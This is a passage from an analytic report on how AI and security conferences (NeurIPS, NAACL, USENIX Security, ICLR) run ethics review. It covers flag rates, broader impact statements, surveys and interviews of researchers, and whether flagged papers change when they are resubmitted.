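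It is unclear whether NeurIPS rejected any of the four papers in 2020 on ethical grounds alone. Prunkl and colleagues write that the conference did not reject papers solely on the basis of the impact statement, but also that four of the referred papers were rejected. Both can be true, since a paper with a good impact statement may still use data without consent. They do not give the grounds for the four decisions. Luccioni and colleagues report that people were still asking in 2022 whether ethical issues alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper, a year after the 2021 chairs had rejected one on ethical grounds.

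The 2021 chairs turned that paper down because its authors could not realistically have made the required changes before the deadline for final versions. They accepted eight others on the condition that the authors make stated changes, and all eight got in. If those eight are among the 42, about one in five of the flagged papers that reached the conference had to change first. Conditional acceptance was far more common than rejection, but most comments led to neither. Ethics reviewers often just asked authors to discuss an issue in the paper, though they sometimes recommended new experiments, a different dataset or limits on distributing code.

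The earlier report's figures for 2022 add up to 500 flagged papers. The later report's add up to 474, with fewer in the main track and more in the datasets track. The later table is labelled "preliminary", but neither report explains the difference. The final decisions on the four severe cases are also missing. The ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance, but the datasets track's chairs made the decisions.

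### How consistently reviewers flag papers

Whether a paper receives an ethics review depends heavily on who reads it. In 2021, 97% of flagged papers were flagged by only one reviewer. That year NeurIPS also sent 882 submissions to two separate committees as an experiment. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, with only three papers in common. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the reviewers were responding to something in the papers. Still, a paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other.

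Specialists disagreed too when two ethics reviewers read each of 202 flagged papers. Based on the percentages that Bengio and colleagues give, both found an ethical issue in about 39% of these papers, neither did in about 35%, and they split on the remaining 26%. Some flags had nothing to do with ethics, because the original reviewers had used them for plagiarism (which the form wrongly listed as an example) or for papers they disliked. The conference accepted 16% of flagged papers and 25.6% of others, but dislike may explain part of this gap.

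The opposite error, a problem that no reviewer flags, is harder to count. Late in the 2021 review, the program chairs searched the submissions for the names of withdrawn datasets and for work on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. They found papers that reviewers should have flagged. The 2022 organisers searched again, but these searches can find only the kinds of problem that organisers already have in mind.

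### Which risks the categories catch

The system is best at catching problems with data and the treatment of people. The 2021 chairs' list of common issues includes faces and voices collected without consent, datasets still in use after their creators withdrew them, poor treatment of online workers, and studies on people done without ethics board review. In 2023, discrimination and bias drew the most flags in the main track (122), followed by privacy and security (91), inadequate evaluation of data and algorithms (83), and inappropriate applications (76).

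Ethics reviewers also consider misuse. In 2021 they dealt with text and image generators that could produce disinformation, and with attacks on working systems whose owners had received no warning. Under the current Code, authors should consider whether someone could use their technology to injure or kill people, and whether it could cause serious accidents. They should also follow the system owner's disclosure procedure if they expose a security flaw. The Code's reading list includes an article on the dual use of drug-discovery software.

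The form has no way to mark how severe the harm could be, so a tool for guessing passwords and a tool for designing a pathogen could both be filed under "safety and security". The published counts don't show severity either, because until 2023 that category did not exist separately, and a flag for "privacy and security" might have concerned a missing consent form. None of the chairs' reports gives a figure for catastrophic misuse.

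Neither the Code's list of concerns nor the eight categories include loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can no longer stop it. A reviewer worried about it could choose "safety and security", since the Code mentions harmful side effects and accidents. But the form would not prompt a reviewer who had not already thought of it.

Reviewers' expertise is another limit. Of the 105 ethics reviewers in 2021, 92 had a background in discrimination and bias and 34 in privacy and security. The organisers' seven categories of expertise did not include weapons, biology or the control of advanced AI. Judging a dual-use result is also harder than checking whether a paper names a withdrawn dataset or reports an ethics board's approval, which a reviewer can do in an hour. The reviewer would have to estimate whether publication would help attackers more than defenders,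 within about two weeks and for up to five papers.

### NAACL 2021: is a conference the right place?

Researchers in language technology ran a similar process at the 2021 conference of NAACL, the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Reviewers flagged 143 of 1,797 main-track papers, or 8%, nearly three times the NeurIPS rate that year. Two smaller tracks brought the total to 156. Reviewers had to justify each flag briefly in writing, and the ethics chairs removed flags that lacked a reason or substance. That left 113 papers for a committee of 38 people from 22 countries, none of whom reviewed work from their own country. The ethics chairs said this rule was meant to protect committee members from repercussions (NAACL, 2021).

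Of the 30 papers still under consideration, the ethics chairs recommended accepting 11, conditionally accepting 15 and rejecting four. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) reports only seven conditional acceptances, of which six were published and one was rejected. The counts may differ because the 30 papers came from three tracks and some may have been rejected for other reasons. Most of the conditions concerned the treatment of human subjects, ethics board protocols and the terms of service of websites that authors had taken data from.

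The program chairs valued the process but thought a conference was the wrong place for it, partly because studies reach a conference only after they are finished. Preparing a protocol with an ethics board can take months of questions and corrections, longer than any conference timetable allows. They also felt they lacked the expertise to interpret terms of service. They wanted university boards and legal departments to take over most of the work, and suggested a standing board under the association for authors whose institutions had neither.

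Their argument about timing is hard to dispute, but moving the work to universities has its own problems. Luccioni and colleagues did not make ethics board approval compulsory at NeurIPS because access to such boards varies widely between countries. Most boards would also still not consider later misuse by other people, although the NAACL program chairs hoped that AI researchers would teach the boards about such effects.

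### USENIX Security 2025: a rule with a penalty

The organisers of USENIX Security, one of the four leading conferences on computer security, set stricter rules. For 2025 they required every paper to include an ethics section, however short, and gave authors an extra page for this section and for their plans to share data and code. They also required authors to attest that they had considered the ethics of the work and that their next steps, such as publication, were ethical.

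Many authors missed the new rule. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski et al., 2026) reports that the conference rejected over 20% of submissions in its first cycle, mainly because they had no ethics section. *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) quotes the program chairs as saying that 350 of 2,385 submissions were rejected for breaking the submission policies, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. If the 245 are the rejections that Hantke and colleagues describe, the first cycle had fewer than 1,225 submissions, and the rate of such rejections in the second was about 9% at most.

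Authors evidently learned to include the section to avoid rejection, but the totals don't show whether they changed how they did their research. The rejections were administrative and involved no judgement that the research was unethical. A paper containing a harmless proof could be rejected because it lacked the section, while one describing a reckless experiment would go on to the reviewers if it had a paragraph under the right heading.

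USENIX also expects researchers to report a security flaw to whoever can fix it as soon as they discover it. The conference may reject a paper or demand a revision if the researchers have not done this before submitting and offer no convincing reason for the delay. The report helps defenders even if the paper is never published. USENIX acknowledges in the same guidelines that the most ethical course is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it. It also warns that approval from a university board does not settle whether research is ethical, since such boards cannot be expected to know computer security well.

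Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers, half of them senior figures such as program chairs. More than half said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their work. Some favoured requiring the section in every paper, partly because they thought the papers with the most ethical problems come from researchers who do not realise that ethics applies to them. One program chair said that almost everyone the chair had talked to hated the rule, chiefly because of the automatic rejections. Two junior researchers admitted to copying phrases from other papers or having a language model write the section. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these views and practices are. USENIX kept the requirement for 2026, and its chairs may now reject papers without review for an "inadequate" ethics statement as well as a missing one.

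### What a falling flag rate can mean

In 2023, NeurIPS reviewers flagged 502 of 13,321 submissions for ethics review, or 3.77%, down from 4.37% a year earlier. The ethics chairs believed that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. In the datasets track, submissions more than doubled and the share flagged fell to 11%, from 25% or 18% depending on which 2022 count is right. The chairs were particularly pleased that the number of flagged papers in this track had fallen despite the growth in submissions, from 112 to 107. But their predecessors had reported 81 for 2022, which would mean the number rose.

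In the main track, the new rule that reviewers must name an area could account for the whole decline. By the 2022 chairs' count, 115 of the 419 flags that year named no area, and a manual check found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of those papers. Without the 115, the 2022 rate is 2.9%, below the 3.2% of 2023. The later report's figures, with 80 such flags out of 362, give a 2022 rate of 2.7%. On either count, flags with a stated area became slightly more common in 2023. Some reviewers that year may have picked an area only because they had to, so the increase doesn't prove that conduct worsened.

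The same change complicates the breakdown by subject. The chairs reported that the rate of flags for discrimination and bias had nearly tripled, but they had divided the 2023 counts by the 2022 total. With the 2023 total, the share of flagged papers with such a flag rose from 13% to 31%, a factor of about 2.4. Part of that increase probably comes from concerns that reviewers would have left unlabelled the year before.

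A conference's figures leave out papers that never reach it and papers that authors take elsewhere after a rejection. Hantke and colleagues interviewed one security researcher who had seen a leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another leading conference accept it. Problems that reviewers overlook would be easier to measure than these missing papers. Another interviewee suggested that ethics committees examine a random sample of papers, flagged or not. A conference could use the results to estimate how much its reviewers miss.

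Organisers would reply that ethics review shouldn't be judged by rejections and flags, because its purpose is to teach. The 2021 NeurIPS chairs called their reviews "educational, not prohibitive" and wanted to encourage reflection, and the NAACL ethics chairs thought a punitive process would be counterproductive. On this view, a good review improves the authors' next project, whatever happens to the current one. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford said the NeurIPS process helped prompt their own internal reviews, which can begin before a project starts.

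The records only partly support this reply. In 2021 authors responded to 140 of 452 ethics reviews (31%), and some said the comments had led to significant improvements. Authors who did not respond may have taken the advice or ignored it. A former program chair in the security study doubted that teaching is enough, since people willing to act unethically have no reason to stop if no conference ever rejects them. The number of flags cannot settle this disagreement, because successful teaching could lower it by giving reviewers less to flag or raise it by making reviewers better at noticing problems.

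## Texts, surveys and interviews: what researchers say about harms

If conferences teach authors to think about harm, some of that thinking should appear in their papers. The NeurIPS papers of 2020 are a good place to check this because every accepted paper had to include an impact statement. Two groups of researchers analysed these statements soon afterwards, one by reading a sample closely and the other mostly by counting.

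### The compulsory statements of 2020

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read statements from the conference's papers in random order, without a fixed list of topics. One of them grouped similar passages into themes, and all three met regularly to check the groupings. They stopped after 300 statements, when further reading added little, and then counted how often the main themes appeared.

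Efficiency was the most common theme, appearing in 30% of statements, followed by bias and fairness (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Effects on work and effects on the media, including misinformation, each appeared in 6%. Authors often presented a faster algorithm as a benefit without explaining what it would mean for anyone outside the field. Bias and privacy were also among the concerns that NeurIPS reviewers flagged most in 2023. This overlap is unsurprising, since authors and reviewers come from the same community and probably have the same blind spots.

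Authors who mentioned harm often did so briefly. Some added a sentence about misuse to the end of an otherwise favourable statement. Others argued that their method only improved on existing ones and so made nothing new possible. In 9% of statements, authors wrote that their work was theoretical and therefore had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. In another 10%, authors described possible or indirect effects even though their work was also theoretical.

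Twenty-one percent of the statements included advice on using AI safely or effectively, such as checking a model's assumptions before relying on it. In 24%, authors said who should act on their recommendations, usually practitioners, companies, policymakers or researchers in general. A few accepted some of the responsibility themselves.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, covered all 1,898 papers. The statements had a mean length of 169 words and a median of 138. The researchers counted any statement longer than 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones individually. By this method, they found that 185 papers (10%) had opted out, for example by stating that the requirement was "not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for application papers. By contrast, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 had a statement of 4,337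 words, and some of its authors had worked mainly on analysing the model's risks.

Ashurst and colleagues also counted synonyms to see whether authors gave benefits and harms equal attention. On average, words like "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and words like "negative" 3.6 times, while words like "strength" appeared 1.3 times and words like "limitation" 0.6 times. This is a crude measure, as they acknowledge, because an author can promise to help hospitals without using any synonym for "positive". But in their close reading, Nanayakkara and colleagues also found authors who left out harms altogether, which supports the word counts.

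The optimism has several possible explanations. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) suggests that authors may write strategically, with reviewers in mind. Ashurst and colleagues think some authors confused the requirement with the impact sections of grant applications, which mostly ask about benefits. They also note that about a third of the papers had both academic and company affiliations, so commercial interests may have influenced academics too. The statements alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

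The impact statements also cannot show whether anyone changed a project. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded from the text, which looked back on finished work, that most authors wrote their statements near the end of the research. NeurIPS announced the requirement when many projects were already well advanced, so 2020 was a poor test of whether writing about harm changes what researchers build.

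### What changed when the statement became optional

In 2021 NeurIPS stopped requiring a separate impact statement and encouraged authors to discuss negative impacts wherever they liked. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) searched that year's published papers and their appendices for phrases such as "societal impact" and found statements in 768 papers, or 33%. In 2020, 90% of papers had contained at least an attempt at a statement.

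The two percentages come from different methods, and the search would miss a discussion that used none of the chosen phrases. Liu and colleagues checked a dozen papers in which the search had found nothing, and none discussed societal impact. Because the sample was so small, the search could still have missed discussions in up to 22% of such papers. Even if it had, only about 48% of papers would have a statement, so the fall was large.

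Most authors in 2020 therefore seem to have written statements only because NeurIPS required them. However, the page rules also changed. Statements didn't count towards the page limit in 2020 but did in 2021, and although NeurIPS allowed an extra page, authors could fill it with other material. The 2021 statements in the main text were also shorter, with a median length of 113 words, compared with 136 for all statements in 2020.

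Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 statements. NeurIPS had asked for negative impacts, but 36% of the statements also discussed positive ones. Authors described malicious users in 14% of the statements and warned against using the method in the wrong setting or for the wrong task in 18%. The harms ranged from faked videos to assistance with biochemical weapons. Authors often left prevention to others by telling practitioners to take care without explaining how, arguing that the whole subfield had the same problem, or leaving the matter to future work.

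Only 11% of the statements proposed a way to reduce a harm, and 2.2% (five statements) described one that the authors had carried out. In one of the five, authors concerned about the energy needed to train large models reported developing a method that needed less computation. If the sample is typical, about 4% of all NeurIPS papers that year had a statement proposing a remedy, and fewer than 1% had a statement reporting a remedy already carried out. Some authors may have taken precautions without mentioning them in a statement, so these figures are not estimates of how many acted.

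The ethics reviewers also asked for discussion more often than for action. Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. Reviewers recommended identifying or discussing a problem in 51% of the reviews and taking steps to reduce one in 27%. Those steps were sometimes only a longer discussion of possible remedies. Reviewers asked authors to add material in 67% of reviews and to remove something in 6%.

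Authors who replied always accepted at least some of the suggestions. One team agreed to replace an image dataset that its creators had withdrawn, explaining that it had used the dataset only because an earlier paper had. But the public reviews probably give too favourable a picture. They exclude 215 rejected papers, and authors replied to 58% of the public reviews, compared with 31% of all ethics reviews that year.

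### Naming a risk and acting on it

Research on offensive security shows how much warnings and precautions can differ. Researchers in this field build AI agents that carry out penetration tests, which are attempts to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. Such an agent could also be used against someone who has not agreed to a test, so its dual-use risk is hard to overlook.

Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined how researchers report the ethics of such work. The 2026 revision covers 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, which they found by searching a publication database and following citations of two early papers. They scored each paper on eleven criteria based on the rules of security conferences and the Menlo Report, a 2012 set of ethical principles for computing research. One author coded the papers, two language models coded them again, and both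 authors reviewed the disagreements.

In 57% of the papers, the researchers recognised that others could misuse their work. In 15%, they reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access for security reasons, disclosing a newly found flaw, or giving defenders advice specific to AI agents. The share rises to about a third if general security advice is included. In 91% of the papers, they described safeguards used during the study itself, such as isolated test systems or human confirmation of the agent's actions, but these do not protect the public once someone else has the agent.

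The comparison between papers that released their code or prompts and papers that did not is more surprising:

| | Released code or prompts | Did not release them |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 27 | 27 |
| Recognised dual use | 19 (70%) | 12 (44%) |
| Reported a concrete countermeasure | 4 (15%) | 4 (15%) |

The researchers who released their tools were more likely to warn about misuse. Counting only warnings would therefore make their papers look more responsible, so surveys need to count separately how many researchers name a risk and how many act on it.

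Recognising dual use may still encourage researchers to act on it. Of the papers that recognised it, 52% offered at least general defensive advice, compared with 9% of the others. Concrete countermeasures appeared in 23% and 4% respectively, but this difference could be due to chance because there were so few papers.

The gap may be smaller than it looks, partly because some researchers may have kept their code private for safety reasons without saying so. In 43% of the papers, they did not mention whether the code was available. Happe and Cito recalculated the figures as if all of these researchers had withheld their code for safety. They also counted general advice as a countermeasure and assumed that anyone who protected the experiment had recognised the risk of misuse. Under these assumptions the gap is much smaller, with researchers recognising the risk in 96% of the papers and responding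 to it in 70%.

Peer review made no visible difference to how often papers discussed ethics. The 19 papers found through citations, most available only as preprints, did so more often than the 35 from the publication database, but the samples were too small for the differences to be statistically significant. Most of the papers predate the security conferences' 2026 rules, so they serve mainly as a baseline. Happe and Cito expect the gap to persist under those rules, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing who might be harmed. They would rather have conferences ask which concrete steps prevent the harm and how much of it remains.

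### What authors thought of the NeurIPS requirement

Surveys and interviews can help explain why authors write so little about harm. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports the results of an anonymous online survey about the new NeurIPS broader impact requirement. The survey received 50 responses, about three-quarters of them from people who had submitted a paper. Because anyone with the link could answer, the survey has no response rate, and the answers may not represent NeurIPS authors as a whole.

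Most people who had submitted papers spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% wrote it with only their co-authors. More than three-quarters believed that it had not affected the decision on their paper, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge it. If authors believed this, it was sensible to write a short statement, since extra work would not have benefited them.

Of the respondents, 44% thought "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement and 56% did not. Some supporters valued being made to reflect. One critic wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." When asked what would have helped, 92% wanted examples of good statements. NeurIPS had provided only a few, which it could fix more easily than a lack of interest.

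### Why researchers who care about harm rarely plan for it

For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists about the whole research process. The interviewees worked at ten North American research universities and ranged from doctoral students to full professors. Nine worked mainly in AI or related areas. All 20 thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of their research, but none did so proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. When they considered consequences in advance, it was usually because a grant application, ethics board or conference required it.

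Yet 18 of the 20 could recall unintended consequences from their own work. Some thought their good intentions made harm unlikely, or that too few people would use a research prototype for it to matter. Several relied on the university's ethics board to catch harms to society, although these are generally outside its remit. Doctoral students expected their supervisors to notice risks, while some professors thought students were well prepared because they had taken ethics courses.

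Three interviewees had ended a project or dropped an idea. One changed topics after people on Reddit raised a problem the researcher had not considered. Another proposed an idea early in a doctorate, and the supervisor turned it down because of its possible harmful uses. Conference records would not show that decision, because the work never began.

The interviewees had little faith in written statements. One said that authors think about society "when they are writing" and not "when they are designing studies". Another doubted that reviewers took the statements seriously. The interviewees wanted guidelines, examples of past mistakes, and advice on when to bring in an outside expert. Do and colleagues also found that pressure to publish quickly discouraged researchers from thinking about society, and a guideline would not remove that pressure.

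### Support for review before publication

The largest of these surveys of AI researchers took place in September and October 2019, before NeurIPS introduced its statement. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia and had fewer citations.

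Fifty-nine percent agreed that machine learning institutions should review research before publication, but only 20% agreed strongly. Review here meant a strong norm or policy of serious, informed discussion about the ethics of publishing. Respondents were not asked whether anyone should have the power to stop a paper, so a researcher could support such discussions and still oppose a committee with a veto. The question covered universities, companies and governments, which can act earlier than a conference.

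Of the researchers surveyed, 84% thought authors must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. On average, though, respondents thought researchers should be encouraged to share models. The answers leave room for exceptions but do not show how many exceptions researchers would accept.

Of the bodies that might shape advanced AI, survey respondents also trusted scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations most, ahead of technology companies and far ahead of the military. Academic bodies that tried to set publication norms would therefore have started with some goodwill, at least in 2019. Much has changed since then, including the power of the models researchers might release, so the survey by Zhang and colleagues is a historical baseline rather than a measure of current opinion.

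A 2025 *Nature* survey had ten times as many respondents (5,229), but it covered academics in general and asked about using AI in writing and peer review. According to *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), more than 90% accepted AI for editing or translation under at least some conditions. More than 60% objected to having AI write an initial review report, while 57% accepted it as an aid to a human reviewer. Many journals have policies on AI use, but authors' disclosures are rarely visible in published articles, according to the same paper.

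### How security researchers see their conferences' rules

For their 2026 study, Hantke and colleagues analysed 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences, dating back to 1998, and 37 review forms from 2019 onwards. They also searched the conferences' papers from 2000 to 2024 for vocabulary related to ethics. Their 20 interviews, carried out between April 2025 and January 2026, showed mixed feelings about USENIX's compulsory ethics section.

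The documents show that formal rules spread gradually. USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in its call for papers in 2013, and the other three conferences followed by 2017. Two of the conferences set up ethics committees in 2022. Interviewees attributed this partly to a controversy over researchers who had submitted deliberately flawed code to the Linux operating system. The Menlo Report appeared in 2012, but no call for papers mentioned it until 2022. The share of accepted papers containing ethics vocabulary rose from almost none in the early 2000s to 22% by 2024. USENIX had not yet made the ethics section compulsory, so authors were writing more about ethics without a universal requirement. Some of the increase may have come from a growing number of studies involving people, in which authors have long discussed ethics.

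The conferences had never clearly set out what their ethics rules were meant to achieve, so Hantke and colleagues asked the interviewees. They summarise the answers as two main goals, raising ethical awareness and preventing the publication of unethical work. Their detailed analysis separates effects on the outside world, the research community, individual researchers and the field's reputation. How people judge the rules depends on which goal they have in mind. Eighteen interviewees mentioned improving the community. The two who did not were concerned with avoiding harm and legal liability, and both thought the conferences had done enough.

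Only seven of the 20 interviewees, five senior and two junior, reported any training in ethics. Conferences tend to leave this training to universities, but several interviewees said that researchers in their field lacked it. Two of the most popular proposals were teaching material for specific research methods and adding outside ethics experts to the committees, which each received an average rating of 4.6 out of 5. An award badge for outstanding ethical work averaged only 2.45, because interviewees doubted that anyone could measure ethics fairly and thought that good conduct should be the minimum. The interviewers had told interviewees to ignore feasibility, which probably raised the ratings of the more expensive ideas.

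*Consistency.* Half of the interviewees complained that conferences changed their guidelines from year to year. The rules also differ between conferences, so authors who resubmit a rejected paper may have to rewrite its ethics section. One senior researcher thought the chairs ran too many experiments with the rules and did not evaluate them. Many wanted common standards. The proposal for a single ethics board for all four conferences scored 4.0 on average, but even its supporters doubted that separate organisations could share the cost and responsibility. They suggested a joint body that would set principles and leave individual cases to each conference.

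On review forms, interviewees preferred written explanations to numbers, rating free-text comments to authors 4.35 on average and numerical ethics scores 2.55. A score may help a committee decide which paper to read first, but an author can't tell from it what to change.

After USENIX's first round of rejections, some interviewees worried that strictly enforcing compulsory ethics sections would lead authors to write them without thinking. One senior researcher compared it to complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse the same password. Several warned that authors would use language models to write the section. Hantke and colleagues still recommend that every paper address ethics, but would let authors answer a few questions first and exempt themselves from a longer discussion if the answers raise no concerns. A short checklist gives authors less text to copy, though they can also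 tick boxes without thinking.

This warning also matters for future research on impact statements. In 2020, a long and specific statement was at least a sign that someone had spent time on it. A language model can now write one in seconds, so length and vocabulary are much weaker evidence of effort than they were when Ashurst and colleagues counted words.

### What self-report can and cannot establish

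Researchers' own accounts are good evidence of how they understand a rule and why they do not follow it. Counting flags could not have revealed that authors believed reviewers ignored their statements, or that students and professors each relied on the other to notice risks. Interviews can also prove that something happens. Do and colleagues found that three of their 20 interviewees had abandoned projects, so concern about harm does sometimes stop research. We cannot estimate how often from a sample that small, chosen for variety.

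The answers also vary in credibility. People like to appear responsible, and those who care about ethics are more likely to agree to an interview about it, so flattering answers are less reliable than unflattering ones. Researchers have little reason to invent an admission that they never plan for harm, or that they copied an ethics section from another paper. The 59% support for review before publication deserves more caution, because respondents can agree in a survey without committing to anything.

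Researchers may say they want early ethics advice and still not seek it, so a survey showing demand would not be enough to predict use. Three junior researchers in the security study wished they could consult an ethics committee before starting a project. Two senior researchers recalled that such a service had closed, partly because hardly anyone used it. The junior researchers may not have known about it, or the researchers with the most serious problems may not have realised that they needed advice.

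Self-reports are least reliable about what caused a change. A researcher who says that an ethics section changed her thinking cannot know what she would have done without it, and her paper may show only the final version of the project. Evidence of changed conduct has to come from the research itself, which is why Nishi and colleagues, who interviewed researchers whose ICLR papers had been flagged, also tracked what happened to those papers when they were resubmitted.

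## Follow-up studies: whether research changes after ethics review

Nishi and colleagues' comparison, published in September 2026, used several hundred papers that reviewers had flagged at ICLR. Stanford University has moved the review to the start of a project, before researchers receive their grant.

### Flagged papers and their later versions

ICLR suits this kind of study because it publishes rejected papers along with their reviews. Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 and searched the reviews for a ticked box asking for an ethics review. They found 2,498 flagged submissions. The yearly number rose from 107 in 2022, the first year with public flags, to 1,100 in 2026, which was 44% of the total.

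Nishi and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, for later versions of the 1,857 of these papers that ICLR rejected or their authors withdrew. Authors often change the title, abstract, scope or list of co-authors between submissions, so the researchers searched for variants of the title combined with surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. The search produced 6,618 candidates. They compared the 601 best matches with the original papers and confirmed that 446 were resubmissions of the same project.

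They then found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the parts of the two versions it referred to. They separated changes of wording from changes to procedures (such as consent, release, access and oversight) and to methods (data, models, evaluations and experimental design). The four researchers coded the papers themselves and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they don't report how often two of them agreed on the same paper.

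The table gives their results. The examples in the last column are invented. In them, a reviewer objected to the persuasive language model because the team had collected forum posts without asking the people who wrote them.

| Change after the flag | Resubmissions | Share | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 48.7% | The team describes the same data collection in the same words |
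| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34.3% | The team lists the lack of consent as a limitation and keeps the posts |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% | The team asks for consent, deletes the posts of those who refuse and retrains the model |
| Primarily procedures | 14 | 3.1% | The team keeps the posts but lets only approved researchers see them |
| Primarily methods | 5 | 1.1% | The team removes usernames from the posts and trains the model again |

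In 76 of the 446 resubmissions (17%), the authors changed their procedures, methods or both. Some added safety evaluations or obtained consent, and others sought approval from an ethics board, removed identifiers or limited access to their data. In the other 370, the research the reviewer had objected to looked unchanged.

Liu and colleagues found that ethics reviewers at NeurIPS asked for discussion more often than for action, so not all of the 153 rhetorical changes are evasions. An author who added a requested paragraph on misuse did what the reviewer wanted, even though the research stayed the same.

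### Concessions that disappear after a rejection

Nishi and colleagues also read the complete review histories of 25 papers. They chose the papers for variety, so the proportions can't be generalized. The research seemed to have changed in 11 papers and not in eight, and in the other six the authors' practice predated the flag. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it, but left the concession out of the next version, once the original reviewers could no longer raise their scores.

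The reviews and scores also gave authors little reason to put ethics first. In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, while the others discussed technical matters. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6, while the others gave it a 4 or a 5. An author hoping to get that paper into the next conference would sensibly start with the technical complaints. Several authors treated the ethical criticism as a dispute over the conventions of their discipline, or as a sign that the reviewer lacked the background to judge.

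The researchers invited authors from all 25 papers to an interview, and three agreed. One described the resubmission as "mostly similar", with an extra table and more metrics, and saw peer review as a way "to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip.

The remaining interview is harder to classify. The author accepted several of the reviewers' concerns as fair, cut the part they disliked, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation. Despite all this new research, the author called the central criticism "really about my presentation" and peer review "really about an editorial process". Authors' accounts of why they revised a paper may therefore not match what a coder would see in the two versions. Three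 volunteers also can't represent the people who wrote 446 papers, and the researchers do not claim they do.

### How much the 17% can show

Sampling error is the smallest uncertainty. With 76 changes in 446 papers, the standard error is √(0.17 × 0.83 / 446), or about 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13.5% to 20.5%. This calculation assumes the 446 papers are a random sample of all flagged papers that ICLR rejected or authors withdrew, which they are not, because the researchers could trace only 24% of those papers.

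Nobody knows what happened to the other 1,411. Some authors may have given up because of the flag, which Nishi and colleagues acknowledge would make the process more influential than their figure suggests. The possible range is very wide:

- If the flag had no effect on any of the missing papers, the share that changed or stopped because of it is 76 / 1,857, or 4%.
- If the flag changed or ended all of them, the share is (76 + 1,411) / 1,857, or 80%.

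Both extremes are unlikely. If the flag changed or ended a tenth of the missing papers, the overall share would be about 12%, lower than the published figure. Even the 4% figure is based on the assumption that the flag caused all 76 observed changes, some of which the authors may have made for other reasons.

The search method is probably biased towards papers that stayed the same. The researchers ranked candidates partly by how closely titles and abstracts matched, so a thoroughly redesigned project would be among the hardest to find. The large group from 2026 had also had less than a year to reappear, and a quick resubmission leaves little time for new experiments. On the other hand, authors abandon rejected papers for many reasons unrelated to ethics, such as poor technical reviews or a student's graduation.

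The study also leaves out the other 641 flagged papers, which were presumably accepted. A conference has most influence over accepted papers, because their authors still have to satisfy its reviewers. The ICLR figure therefore describes what authors do after reviewers have lost their influence, and it should not be applied to ethics review as a whole.

A comparison with technical criticism would help to interpret the 17%. If authors also ignored five out of six technical objections after a rejection, the problem would lie in how they treat reviews generally, but if they acted on most of them, it would be specific to ethics. Nishi and colleagues could check this by coding one technical objection in each of the same 446 pairs. They could also compare papers without a flag, because some authors add safety tests between versions without prompting.

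Some flags also needed no response. Luccioni and colleagues found that flags at NeurIPS in 2022 were mistaken in 103 of 419 cases. If the ICLR flags were mistaken at the same rate, about 336 of the 446 resubmissions had something to fix, and the 76 changes would amount to 23% of those.

Even with these corrections, most authors whose papers could be traced kept the research that a reviewer had objected to. The evidence is much weaker on whether the flags caused the changes that did occur, and on how many projects the flags ended.

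### Carrying flags forward and reviewing earlier

Nishi and colleagues want conferences to require authors who resubmit a paper to confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags. Authors would give the category of the concern and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the concern from scratch. The other reviewers and area chairs would not learn which conference had raised the concern, who had reviewed the paper or what scores it had received.

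This would make it harder for authors to drop a concession unnoticed, and hiding the earlier verdict would partly protect those whose papers were flagged by mistake. But the rule depends on authors being honest. A conference could check a disclosure against ICLR's public records, though not against rejected NeurIPS and ICML papers that authors have kept private. Authors could also submit to a conference that does not ask. The extra work would be considerable. If three-quarters of the 1,100 papers flagged in 2026 were not accepted, as in the sample as a whole, and all of those were resubmitted, other conferences would have about 800 more cases to review.

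A reviewer who knew about the earlier flag would still be looking at a finished project. The researchers therefore also suggest requiring authors to complete a short, early ethics submission before they can submit the full paper. Reviewers could then question the data collection and experimental design while both can still change. The researchers also recommend matching reviewers to papers by field, since authors dismiss criticism more easily if they think the reviewer has misunderstood the work.

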